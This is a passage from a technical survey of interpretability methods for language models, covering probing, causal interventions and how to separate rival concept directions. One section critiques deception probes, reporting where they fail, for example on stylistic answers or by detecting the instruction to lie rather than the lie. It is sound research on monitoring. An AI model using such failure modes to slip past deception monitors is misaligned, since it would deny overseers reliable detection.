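Conditional probing is most useful when rival probes have different inputs. In the preference study by Gilg and colleagues, for example, adding the activations to the text encoder's output would test more directly whether the activations contain information about preferences that the encoder's output lacks. The same test could be applied to word counts and other text baselines.

Conditional probing can set a limit on what one linear probe can add to another, even when both read the same layer's activation. The researcher uses s_A as the baseline and the whole activation h as the representation. Any rival's score is a weighted sum of the entries of h, so it can't add more linearly usable information to s_A than h does. If h adds almost nothing, the researcher can stop looking for rivals at that layer. This test requires enough data to train the larger probe well and a penalty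 on its weights to prevent overfitting. A poorly trained probe may do worse on held-out data than s_A alone, even when h has information to add.

### Removing entropy from deception probes

Deception probes may detect uncertainty rather than deception. A model that is lying may spread its probability over more possible tokens, which raises the entropy of its predictions. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested this explanation in four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes separated honest from deceptive responses in three datasets: factual questions that the model was told to answer honestly or falsely, role-play, and answers that contradict the model's apparent beliefs.

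Kumar estimated entropy at each probe's layer with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. He then removed the variation that correlated with entropy and measured the AUC again. He had decided in advance that a drop of more than 0.10 would support the entropy explanation. The table gives the AUC before and after the removal.

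| Model | Factual questions | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.9998, 0.9998 | 0.9843, 0.9846 | 0.9999, 0.9969 |
| 4B | 0.9990, 0.9952 | 0.9688, 0.9705 | 1.0000, 0.9999 |
| 12B | 0.9998, 0.9999 | 0.9968, 0.9972 | 1.0000, 1.0000 |
| 27B | 0.9995, 0.9989 | 0.9989, 0.9986 | 1.0000, 1.0000 |

The largest drop was 0.0038. Correlations between entropy and the probe's score were at most 0.454 in magnitude, and their sign varied between models and datasets. Kumar concludes that the probes are not entropy detectors.

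That is probably right for entropy as he measured it, but the measure may be poor. In 8 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, average entropy was above 10.7 for both honest and deceptive responses. If these values are in nats, an entropy of 11 equals that of a uniform choice among about 60,000 tokens. The logit lens may therefore have produced mostly noise at those layers, and removing a noisy measure of entropy leaves most of the real entropy in place. Measuring entropy from the model's final predictions would be a better test. The comparison also used the probes' training labels, so it could not show whether entropy helps predict anything else the model does.

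### Style and instructions as rivals

Style was a stronger rival than entropy. Kumar asked the models to answer factual questions in eight styles, such as that of a pirate or a five-year-old child. The mean AUC of the probes trained on ordinary answers fell to 0.652, 0.759, 0.609 and 0.485, in order of model size. When he added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested new probes on the other four, the mean AUC was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. He concludes that narrow training data caused the failures.

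Training on more styles improved the probes much less than those figures suggest. In the second experiment, probes trained without the extra styles already had mean AUCs of 0.916 and 0.921 on the same four test styles. For the 27B model, adding the styles raised the mean AUC by only 0.062. Most of the improvement over the first experiment occurred without them, and Kumar attributes that part to using layer 34 instead of layer 27.

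Kumar also compares nested probes to argue that deception is not a single direction. A probe restricted to the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, had an AUC of 0.609 to 0.804, while one using the first five had 0.908 to 0.990. But the direction of greatest variation need not be the best one for detecting deception. An ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and its AUC was at least 0.998. Better evidence against a universal direction is that probes trained on one kind of deception often failed on others. In the 27B model, the probe trained on factual questions had an AUC of 0.147 for contradicted beliefs.

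The instruction to deceive remains a serious rival explanation for what the probes detect. Between 29 and 41% of the supposedly deceptive responses to factual questions contained the correct answer, because the model had failed to lie. The probes separated honest from deceptive prompts equally well whether the model lied or failed to, with AUCs of 0.998 and 0.999 in the 4B model. Kumar infers that the probes detect the instruction and cannot distinguish successful from failed deception.

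The first inference is plausible, but the second doesn't follow. Both AUCs compare deceptive prompts with honest ones, so the probe could still give successful lies higher scores than failed ones. Comparing two nested models could settle this. One would predict whether the answer was false from the instruction alone, and the other would also use the probe's score. If adding the score improved the prediction on held-out questions, the probe would contain information about the lie beyond the instruction.

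## Does probe accuracy show that a representation drives behaviour?

High probe accuracy does not show that a representation drives a model's behaviour. Accuracy depends only on the activations at one layer and the labels the researcher gives them, while behaviour also depends on what later layers do with those activations. Suppose a researcher probes a layer for truth on a fixed set of statements, then gives every later layer random weights. The model's answers become meaningless, but the probe's accuracy stays the same because the activations at the probed layer have not changed.

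### Four causal structures with the same accuracy

Suppose a model's task is to answer "True" or "False", and a truth probe has an AUC of 0.95. That score is compatible with at least four relations between the probed representation and the model's answer.

| Relation to the answer | Example | Effect of changing only the probed representation |
|---|---|---|
| It drives the answer | Later layers use it to choose between "True" and "False" | The answer changes |
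| It is an unused by-product | The model represents truth, but its answer depends only on what the user told it to say | None |
| It shares a cause with the answer | An early layer works out whether the statement is true. Some components use this result to choose the answer, and others copy it to the activation that the researcher probes | None, although changing the early result changes both |
| It correlates with the real driver | True statements in the data are also more probable, and the model answers by probability | None, if the representation of probability stays the same |

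A model's architecture alone can prevent a representation from affecting a particular output. In an ordinary language model, the last layer's activation at one token affects only the prediction of the next token. A probe might identify true statements perfectly from the last layer's activation at a word in the middle of a prompt, but changing that activation can't affect the answer the model gives after the prompt.

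Scoring the probe on the model's answers instead of the truth can expose a by-product that doesn't predict those answers. Crossed data, in which truth and probability vary independently, can separate the two. But neither method can distinguish a representation that drives the model's answers from an exact copy that doesn't, because both predict the answers equally well on any dataset. Testing whether one representation adds predictive information beyond another has the same limit.

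### What can a probe's weights show?

If accuracy can't identify the cause, a natural next step is to look at which entries of the activation have the largest weights. This can mislead even when the probe is perfect. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain why, using classifiers that predict a person's mental state from brain recordings. Their simplest example has two measurement channels, which could equally be two entries of an activation:

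x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Here s is the signal of interest and d is unrelated noise. With weights of 1 and −1, the classifier computes x₁ − x₂ = s, which is exactly the signal. Both entries get equally large weights, although x₂ contains no information about s and only cancels the noise. The earlier example of truth and topic has the same structure.

An entry without any signal can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the average of x₁ is 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while the average of x₂ is zero in both. The noise in the two entries is negatively correlated, with the covariance matrix

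| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.02 | −0.30 |
| x₂ | −0.30 | 0.15 |

The best weights are proportional to (1, 2). The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for x₁ alone, 0.04 for x₂ alone and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

Haufe and colleagues recommend converting the weights into an "activation pattern", which describes how strongly the signal appears in each entry. In this example, we multiply the weights by the covariance matrix. The pattern's first entry is 1.02 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.42 and its second is −0.30 + 2 × 0.15 = 0, so it correctly locates the signal in x₁. This reverses the earlier conversion of a difference-of-means direction into a logistic regression direction.

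A probe's largest weights can also depend on an arbitrary setting. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, trained logistic regression probes on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with different penalties on the weights. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into features and listed the 30 features with the most weight in each probe. Every probe had a training accuracy of at least 98%, but as the penalty got stronger, the number of listed features shared with the unpenalized probe fell to about 23, then 18, then 4.

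Locating the signal still doesn't show whether the model uses it. If a later layer also computes x₁ − x₂, changing x₂ changes the output, even though x₂ carries no signal. If the later layer uses only x₁, changing x₂ doesn't affect the output. The probe has the same weights and pattern in both cases.

### Decodable without effect, and the reverse

*Probing the Probing Paradigm: Does Probing Accuracy Entail Task Relevance?* addressed this problem in 2020. Soon afterwards, researchers used amnesic probing, which removes a concept from a model's activations and measures the effect on its output. They found that probe performance need not match a concept's importance to the task.

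Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what a probe can decode and what has a causal effect. They trained a vision transformer to count up to ten shapes in synthetic images, which it did with 100% accuracy. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes a token for each one. An additional token, CLS, gathers information from the whole image and supplies the answer. Huang and Chang tested for causal effects with activation patching, which copies an activation from the network's run on one image into its run on another.

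For example, one image contains shapes A and B, and the other contains only A. In the middle layers, copying A's activation from the two-shape image into the one-shape image changed the predicted count from 1 to 2. Since A is the same in both images, the copied activation must have carried some information about the rest of the two-shape image. Yet linear probes recovered the count poorly from such tokens at those layers. In the final layers, probes on these tokens were more than 90% accurate, but copying the activations had no effect.

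Probing and patching also gave different results for the CLS token. Probes could recover the count from it with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the prediction only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still moving information from the shapes to the CLS token in the middle layers and can therefore overwrite the patch.

Part of this result follows from the architecture, because after the last layer only the CLS token can affect the answer. The poor decoding in the middle layers may be partly due to a shortage of data. With 768 entries per activation and only 750 training images, a linear probe could have fitted almost any labelling of those images. The probes succeeded in the final layers with the same amount of data, so the count was at least harder to extract in earlier layers. The study used a single vision model and 20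 pairs of images, so it shows that decodability and causal effect can differ, but not how often they differ in language models.

### Features that matter to the probe and to the model

Tiwari and colleagues looked for a similar gap within one truth probe. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true. For the main analysis they used a truth direction without adjustable settings, which separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. The sparse autoencoder approximates each activation as a sum of feature directions d_i multiplied by their strengths f_i, so the probe's score is approximately

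w·h ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i)

They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by the size of w·d_i, which measures how closely each feature aligns with the probe. They also ranked the features by gradient, which estimates how much a small change in each one would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

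Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The next table gives averages over five runs, with 16 features removed each time.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
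| Chosen by alignment with the probe and strength | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The features most aligned with the probe had over three times as much effect on the probe's score as the shared features, but only half as much effect on the model's answers. One reason is that alignment ignores how active a feature is, so a feature can point in exactly the probe's direction and still contribute little if it is rarely active.

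The 27% and 6% figures probably exaggerate the difference between shared and probe-only features. Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their estimated effect on the answer and excluded such features from the probe-only set, so we would expect some difference from this selection alone. When they ranked features on half the statements and tested removal on the other half, removing shared features changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random features.

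Removing the shared features changed the model's answer from "True" to "False" for 86 of 800 statements, and from "False" to "True" for only 4. Factual accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, which implies that at least 70 of those 86 statements were true. The features therefore seem to make the model more likely to answer "True" when a statement is true, as we would expect from the probe's label. But the model had answered "True" to 89% of the statements beforehand, despite the instruction to answer incorrectly, so we can learn little from the experiment about how a model lies. The experiment also covers only one model, layer, autoencoder and task.

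### Are there separate circuits for encoding and output?

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that models encode concepts and generate text with largely separate mechanisms. They studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B using transcoders, networks that imitate part of each layer's computation with a sparse set of features. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed most to a probe's score and which contributed most to the next token. They then removed the features that were only in the probe's set, only in the next token's set, or in both.

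The table gives the probe's average score in Gemma-2-2B before and after each removal, with the share of prompts where the next token changed in brackets.

| Concept | Before | Probe-only features removed | Token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
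| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying" rely on distinct circuits. However, the probe-only features are by definition those that the tracing method classified as unimportant for the next token, so the fact that removing them rarely changed the token mostly confirms that the method works. The overlap was also substantial, with 46 to 60% of the features in each probe's set appearing in the next token's set. The shared features mattered most for truthfulness, where removing them reduced the probe's score by 93% and changed the next token in two-thirds of prompts.

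Another weakness is the use of the next word as the output, since the word after a toxic quotation may have nothing to do with toxicity. An unchanged word therefore doesn't show that the model would ignore toxicity when asked to moderate the text. The ablations used only 50 prompts per concept, and the token-only sets in Gemma were 1.8 to 4.2 times as large as the probe-only sets. In Llama, the truthfulness probe was only 55.2% accurate, so its results provide little evidence about truth.

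A model may use a concept even when an intervention fails to isolate the concept's effect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, tested BAGEL and Janus-Pro, two models with separate pathways for understanding and generating images. For each pathway, they computed a direction from the difference between average text and image activations, then weakened activations along it while the models solved problems stated only in words. With the generation pathway's direction, accuracy fell by 16.8 and 8.0 percentage points more on spatial problems than on symbolic ones. The understanding pathway also contained decodable spatial information, but weakening activations along its direction damaged performance generally. The models may still use that information for spatial reasoning, in a form this intervention could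 not separate from everything else.

### When is accuracy useful evidence?

Accuracy can narrow the search for causes. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, the 16 features most aligned with the probe changed about eight times as many answers as random features did. Features chosen for both alignment and strength changed 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole probe direction (18.1%). But a linear probe's poor accuracy at a layer doesn't rule that layer out, since Huang and Chang found causal effects where their probes were weak.

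Some decodable directions do drive the output, such as the truth direction that Tiwari and colleagues removed and the vectors for "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT. However, Marks and Tegmark could not have used probe accuracy to determine which of their two truth directions had the larger effect on the model's answers.

Accurate prediction is enough for some purposes. Haufe and colleagues contrast a surgeon, who has to know which brain tissue supports a function before cutting, with the designer of a brain–computer interface for a paralysed patient, who mainly needs to decode the patient's intentions accurately. Like the interface, a monitor that flags deceptive answers for human review can rely on a copy of the relevant representation that the model doesn't use, as long as the model keeps producing that copy. A developer who wants to stop deception by changing a representation, like the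 surgeon, needs to find one that drives the answers.

A probe's predictive accuracy is also not enough to show why a model made a decision. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a language model that interviews job candidates and gives acceptable reasons for its recommendations while relying on race or gender. A probe might recover a candidate's gender from the activations whether or not gender affected the recommendation.

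### Criteria for representation and belief

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023), a philosophy paper, proposes three criteria for the stronger claim that activations represent a property: information, use and misrepresentation. To test these criteria, a researcher trains several successful probes for the property, each standing in for a different way that later layers might extract it.

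The information criterion requires a probe with sufficiently low log-loss on held-out data. It is the only one of the three criteria that a successful probe is enough to meet.

To test for use under Harding's definition, the researcher changes an activation so that all the probes for the property become less certain, while probes for other properties give almost the same predictions as before. If the model then does worse at its task, it was using the information. Whether information counts as used therefore depends on the task. Tiwari and colleagues told their model to answer incorrectly, and removing the shared features made its answers less accurate, so on average it did the assigned task slightly better. The features clearly affected the output, but this result would not count as use for that task.

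A model misrepresents a property when its activations encode that property incorrectly, which would help to explain the model's mistakes. Suppose a model rates "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher can change the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while leaving other properties unchanged. If the explanation is right, the model should rate the sentence as more acceptable. A probe's error alone is weaker evidence, since the probe may have misclassified a word that the model represents correctly.

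Researchers can measure a person's beliefs by offering bets or paying for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and may not be motivated by it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking inside the model for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false and helps to determine the output. They propose four requirements for belief, which a representation can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

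| Criterion | Broad meaning | Can probe scores establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Harding) | The activations carry information about the property | Yes, on held-out data |
| Accuracy (Herrmann and Levinstein) | The representation tends to match the facts | Yes, for the kinds of statement tested |
| Coherence (Herrmann and Levinstein) | It treats related statements consistently, such as a statement and its negation | Only by comparing scores on related statements |
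| Uniformity (Herrmann and Levinstein) | It works in the same way across subjects | Only by testing one frozen probe on many subjects |
| Use (both) | The model relies on it to produce its output | No, this requires an intervention |
| Misrepresentation (Harding) | It can be wrong, and correcting it improves the output | No, this requires an intervention |

A probe for belief shouldn't match the facts perfectly unless the model's beliefs do. If a model represents Sydney as the capital of Australia, the probe should score "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, which lowers its accuracy. Training a probe to match the facts as closely as possible may favour a direction that tracks something other than belief.

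Harding's most demanding condition for rival probes is that an intervention on one property leaves other properties unchanged. An intervention on truth, for example, has to leave the predictions of obedience probes almost unchanged, or the effect on the output could come from obedience. Some rival properties can't be separated this way even in principle, such as a disc's owner and its colour in a given Othello position. Harding treats the condition as an ideal that experiments can only approximate, and accepts that representation is therefore a matter of degree.

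## Which interventions can decide between rival directions?

A researcher tests rival directions by changing the activation along one of them while the model runs and measuring the effect on the output. The main methods make different changes, so an effect supports a different claim for each method. In the table, h is the original activation and v is a direction of length 1. For the last two methods, h_A and h_B are the activations at the same position and layer for inputs A and B, and the researcher changes the model's run on B.

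| Method | New activation | What an effect on the output can show |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | h + αv | Moving along v is enough to change the output |
| Ablation | h − (v·h)v | The output depends on the component along v |
| Concept erasure | h without anything a linear probe can read about the concept | The output depends on linearly decodable information about the concept |
| Interchange along a direction | h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v | This component carries a difference between A and B that affects the output |
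| Interchange in a learned subspace | h_B + QQᵀ(h_A − h_B) | Some subspace can play the concept's role on the inputs tested |

Steering along a direction can change a model's output even if activations hardly vary along that direction in normal use, so it doesn't show that the model relies on the direction. Ablation is better evidence of reliance because it removes a component the activation already had. Many researchers set that component to its average instead of zero, because zero may be an unusual value for it.

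### Erasing a concept

Ablating one probe direction often leaves the concept decodable. In the earlier example, truth moves activations along (1, 0) and topic moves them along (1, 1). If t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and s is the topic, the activation is (t + s, s). Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), and the projection onto it is proportional to t. But ablating this direction leaves (s + t/2, s + t/2), which still depends on t.

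Iterative null-space projection (INLP) therefore trains a linear probe, ablates its direction, and repeats both steps on the result until no new probe does better than chance. In the example, the second probe's direction is (1, 1), and ablating it leaves (0, 0), which removes the information about topic along with the information about truth.

LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, avoids this. Let θ be the difference between the class means, μ the overall mean, Σ the covariance matrix of all the activations, and w = Σ⁻¹θ. For a yes-or-no concept, LEACE computes

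h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·θ)] θ

The formula uses the vector w to measure how much of the concept is present, then subtracts that amount along θ. On the data used to fit the formula, the two classes then have the same mean, so no linear probe can predict the concept better than a constant. Of all linear edits with this property, LEACE changes the activations least on average. In the example it gives (s, s), which removes truth and preserves the topic exactly.

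Both methods erase whatever the labels pick out. If truth and obedience have the same label on every training example, erasing one erases the other, so the researcher still needs crossed data.

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which uses erasure to test what a model relies on. Critics later found that erased information was sometimes still recoverable, and that much of the effect of erasure could come from damage to correlated properties.

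### Interchanging activations

Interchange is another name for activation patching. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of running a model on "The Colosseum is in" and replacing an activation with one from "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model then answers "Paris", the activation carries information about the landmark's location.

To separate rival directions, the researcher replaces only the activation's component along v, because replacing the whole activation would transfer the components along both directions. The researcher also chooses inputs that differ in one concept. To test a truth direction, for example, input A could be a true statement and input B a false one, with both obeying the instruction.

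Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of the activation to replace. The researcher states a causal hypothesis, such as "the model works out whether the statement is true, then reverses the answer if told to lie". For each pair of inputs A and B, the hypothesis predicts how the model should answer B when B's truth value is replaced with A's. Gradient descent adjusts Q, a matrix of k perpendicular unit vectors that define the part to replace, to minimise the model's log-loss on these predicted answers. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes this procedure. The researcher must choose k, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces the manual search with a learned mask.

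The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the model gives the predicted answer. Researchers usually estimate it on a random sample of input pairs because there are too many to test them all. The original paper, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), reports a case with 100% accuracy. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) warns that the measure assumes different variables occupy separate parts of the activation. Rival concepts often violate this assumption.

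### A table of directions against outcomes

To decide between two rival directions, the researcher needs to measure at least two outcomes, whichever method they use. Suppose the rivals are truth and obedience. The researcher gives the model crossed prompts and asks in one test whether a statement is true, and in another whether it follows the instruction, with randomised answer codes. The invented numbers below show how much steering along each direction raises the log-odds of a positive answer.

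| Direction added | Says the statement is true | Says it follows the instruction | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +3.0 | +0.1 | 97% |
| Obedience | +0.2 | +2.5 | 96% |
| 100 random directions, middle 95% | −0.3 to +0.3 | −0.3 to +0.3 | 98% on average |

Each direction changes its own outcome and leaves the other within the random range. The most informative comparison is between the two directions within each column, because one outcome may be easier to change than the other. The truth direction has the larger effect on the first outcome and the obedience direction has the larger effect on the second, a reversal that can't result from one outcome being easier to change.

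With only the first column, the researcher would know that the truth direction affects judgements of truth, but not whether it does so through the model's representation of truth. A direction that made every answer more positive would raise both outcomes. If both directions raised both outcomes equally, they could be two estimates of one direction. If neither had any effect, the researcher would learn little, because the intervention may have failed. Yu and colleagues' steering result shows why the second outcome matters. They had to examine cases where the high-probability answer was wrong to discover that their vector for correct answers favoured high-probability answers.

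Even when two concepts are distinct, an intervention on one may also change the outcome used to measure the other. If one concept causes the other, changing the cause should change both outcomes, while changing the effect should change only its own.

### Equal lengths, random directions and coherent output

The directions in the table should have the same length, because adding a longer vector usually has a larger effect. Testing each direction at several values of α is even better, since one may work at a small value and the other only at a large one.

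Random directions of the same length as the probe direction show what a push does regardless of its meaning, but they are an easy baseline to beat. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula by which a random direction in 4,096 dimensions captures on average only 1/4,096 of the squared gradient of the model's loss. A probe direction may capture more merely because it lies where activations vary a lot. A more demanding control is to shuffle the labels, compute a difference of means and rescale it to the same length, which produces random directions that favour the dimensions in which activations vary most. A direction for an unrelated concept, such as the tense of the sentence, is another useful control.

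Strong steering can also break the model, which may then produce the expected word by accident. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) guard against this by having a language model give each steered reply three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that scores 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. They choose the steering strength on half of the instructions and measure its effect on the other half.

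AxBench tested 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models and ranked methods separately for detecting a concept and for steering towards it. Representation-based methods, such as difference of means, were best at detection. For steering, prompting was best and fine-tuning came next. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. Ranking high on detection is therefore not evidence that a method will rank high on steering.

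However, the training data for these directions confound each concept with the model that wrote the replies. GPT-4o-mini wrote the replies that express the concept, while the model under study wrote those that don't, so a direction could partly represent GPT-4o-mini's style. The detection test includes harder negative examples that GPT-4o-mini also wrote, which should penalise a detector of style, but the directions used for steering come from the confounded data.

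### Did the intervention change its target and little else?

An intervention that produces coherent output may have changed the model's representation of obedience rather than truth. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) use validation probes to check which property an intervention changed. They train these probes on separate data from the probes that guide the intervention, and they balance the validation data so that the two properties are independent.

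Completeness measures how fully an intervention changes its target. If the aim is to switch a two-valued property to a new value, completeness is the probability P that the validation probe gives to that value. If the aim is to remove the property, the probe should give each value a probability of ½, and completeness is 1 − |2P − 1|. If the probe still gives one value a probability of 0.9 after removal, completeness is 0.2.

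Selectivity measures how little the other property changes. If the validation probe for that property reports probability p before the intervention and p′ after it, selectivity is

1 − |p′ − p| / max(p, 1 − p)

A change from 0.8 to 0.6 gives 0.75. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity. (This selectivity is unrelated to the one that Hewitt and Liang defined with control tasks.)

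The experiments used BERT and sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the model must choose "locks" or "lock". The target property was the number (singular or plural) of the subject, "boy", and the other property was the number of the nearer noun, "keys". The table gives results for the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
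|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches the value, using INLP's directions | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches the value by following a non-linear probe's gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property from a small subspace | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

BERT chose the right verb 98.6% of the time without intervention and almost never after AlterRep. But even AlterRep disturbed the representation of the other noun. Gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a general tradeoff in which a more powerful intervention may be more complete but do more collateral damage.

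The low scores for removal may partly be an artefact of how removal is checked. Canby and colleagues point out that every English noun has a grammatical number, so no real sentence corresponds to the activation after removal. The validation probes were not trained on such activations and may still classify them confidently. This makes switching a concept's value easier to verify than removing the concept when comparing rival directions.

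To separate truth from obedience, the researcher would need a validation probe for each and should report both readings before and after every intervention. These probes must also be trained on crossed data, where truth and obedience vary independently. If the validation probe for truth actually tracks obedience, the researcher will mistake an intervention on obedience for an intervention on truth.

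### When the directions overlap

Rival directions are rarely perpendicular, so steering along one also moves the activation along the other. The usual remedy is to subtract the overlap. For unit vectors v_T (truth) and v_O (obedience), the researcher computes

v_O − (v_O·v_T)v_T

and rescales the result to length 1. This leaves truth intact and assigns everything the two directions share to truth. Doing the same to v_T assigns the shared part to obedience.

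This invented example shows how much the order can matter. Let v_T = (1, 0) and v_O = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Suppose moving the activation by (a, b) changes the log-odds of "true" by 3a + b and the log-odds of "follows the instruction" by 3b.

| Direction added | "True" | "Follows the instruction" |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | +3.0 | 0.0 |
| Obedience | +2.6 | +2.4 |
| Obedience with truth removed | +1.0 | +3.0 |
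| Truth with obedience removed | +1.8 | −1.8 |

Squared effects along perpendicular directions add up, and for the first outcome they total 10. If truth comes first, it accounts for 3.0² = 9 of the 10, or 90%. If obedience comes first, truth accounts for only 1.8² = 3.24, or 32%. A researcher who reported only one order could make either concept look like the main influence on the answer. Truth therefore accounts for between 32% and 90%, depending on which concept is assigned the part they share.

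Subtracting the overlap can even create interference. In the example with truth and topic, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) overlap, but a later layer could read truth as the first entry minus the second. Steering along (1, 1) then changes the topic without affecting the truth reading. Making the topic direction perpendicular to truth turns it into (0, 1), and steering along this new direction changes the truth reading by −1. Steering leaves the truth reading unchanged only if the direction is perpendicular to the weights that read truth, which may differ from the direction that represents truth. The researcher doesn't know the weights that later layers use, but can estimate them with the validation probe.

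Order matters for ablation too. If the researcher ablates v_T and then v_O, the second step puts back some of the component along v_T. To remove both components, the researcher has to project out the plane that v_T and v_O span.

### Two truth directions and a likelihood direction

Marks and Tegmark obtained their figures of 13% for logistic regression and 77% for difference of means from one pair of truth directions in LLaMA-2-13B. They also steered with directions fitted to text whose last word was either likely or unlikely, and repeated all the experiments in LLaMA-2-70B. The table gives the effect on statements about Spanish words. An effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones, or labelled true statements "FALSE" as confidently as it labelled false ones.

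| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
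| Likely text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The large advantage of difference of means in the 13B model mostly disappeared in the 70B model, where logistic regression was slightly better at making true statements look false.

The pushes in the comparison also differed in length. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it moved its own probe's score from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. For difference of means, this gives the vector from the average representation of false statements to that of true ones. For logistic regression, it gives only the projection of that vector onto the probe's direction, which can't be longer and may be much shorter. If the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.3, the logistic regression push would be 30% as long. Part of the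 gap may therefore come from length. Matching the shifts in probe score is reasonable for some purposes, but a claim about which direction matters more needs results at several lengths.

In the 70B model, the likelihood direction moved false statements further towards "TRUE" (0.68) than the truth direction from statements about cities (0.58). These statements were about Spanish words, and their truth had a 0.95 correlation with the probability the model gave to the text, so making a statement seem more likely may be enough to make the model call it true. The truth directions clearly do better than the likelihood direction only at moving true statements towards "FALSE".

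One obvious next step would be to steer on negated statements, such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'", where the correlation between truth and likelihood is −0.89. Pushing towards truth should then have the opposite effect to pushing towards likelihood. Marks and Tegmark used negated statements to test their probes' accuracy, and probes trained on likely text did worse than chance on data where truth and likelihood disagreed. However, they report steering results only for the statements without negation.

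### Harmfulness and refusal

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two kinds of request could represent either harmfulness or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) computes two directions as differences of means, one for harmfulness at the last token of the user's request and one for refusal at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes some formatting after the request. The first outcome measured couldn't distinguish the two directions.

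Adding either direction to harmless requests in Llama 3 caused refusals. The refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction at its best layer and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. The directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2, but we can't infer what either direction means from a small overlap.

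They therefore added a task that reverses the expected answer. After the request, they ask the model whether the request could cause harm and instruct it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the answer should switch to "Certainly" if the intervention makes the model represent the request as harmful, but stay "No" if it only makes the model more inclined to refuse. The results for this task come from Qwen2.

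| Direction added to a harmless request | Response to the request | Answer about harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accepts | "No" |
| Harmfulness | Refuses more often | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Refusal | Refuses more often | Mostly stays "No" |

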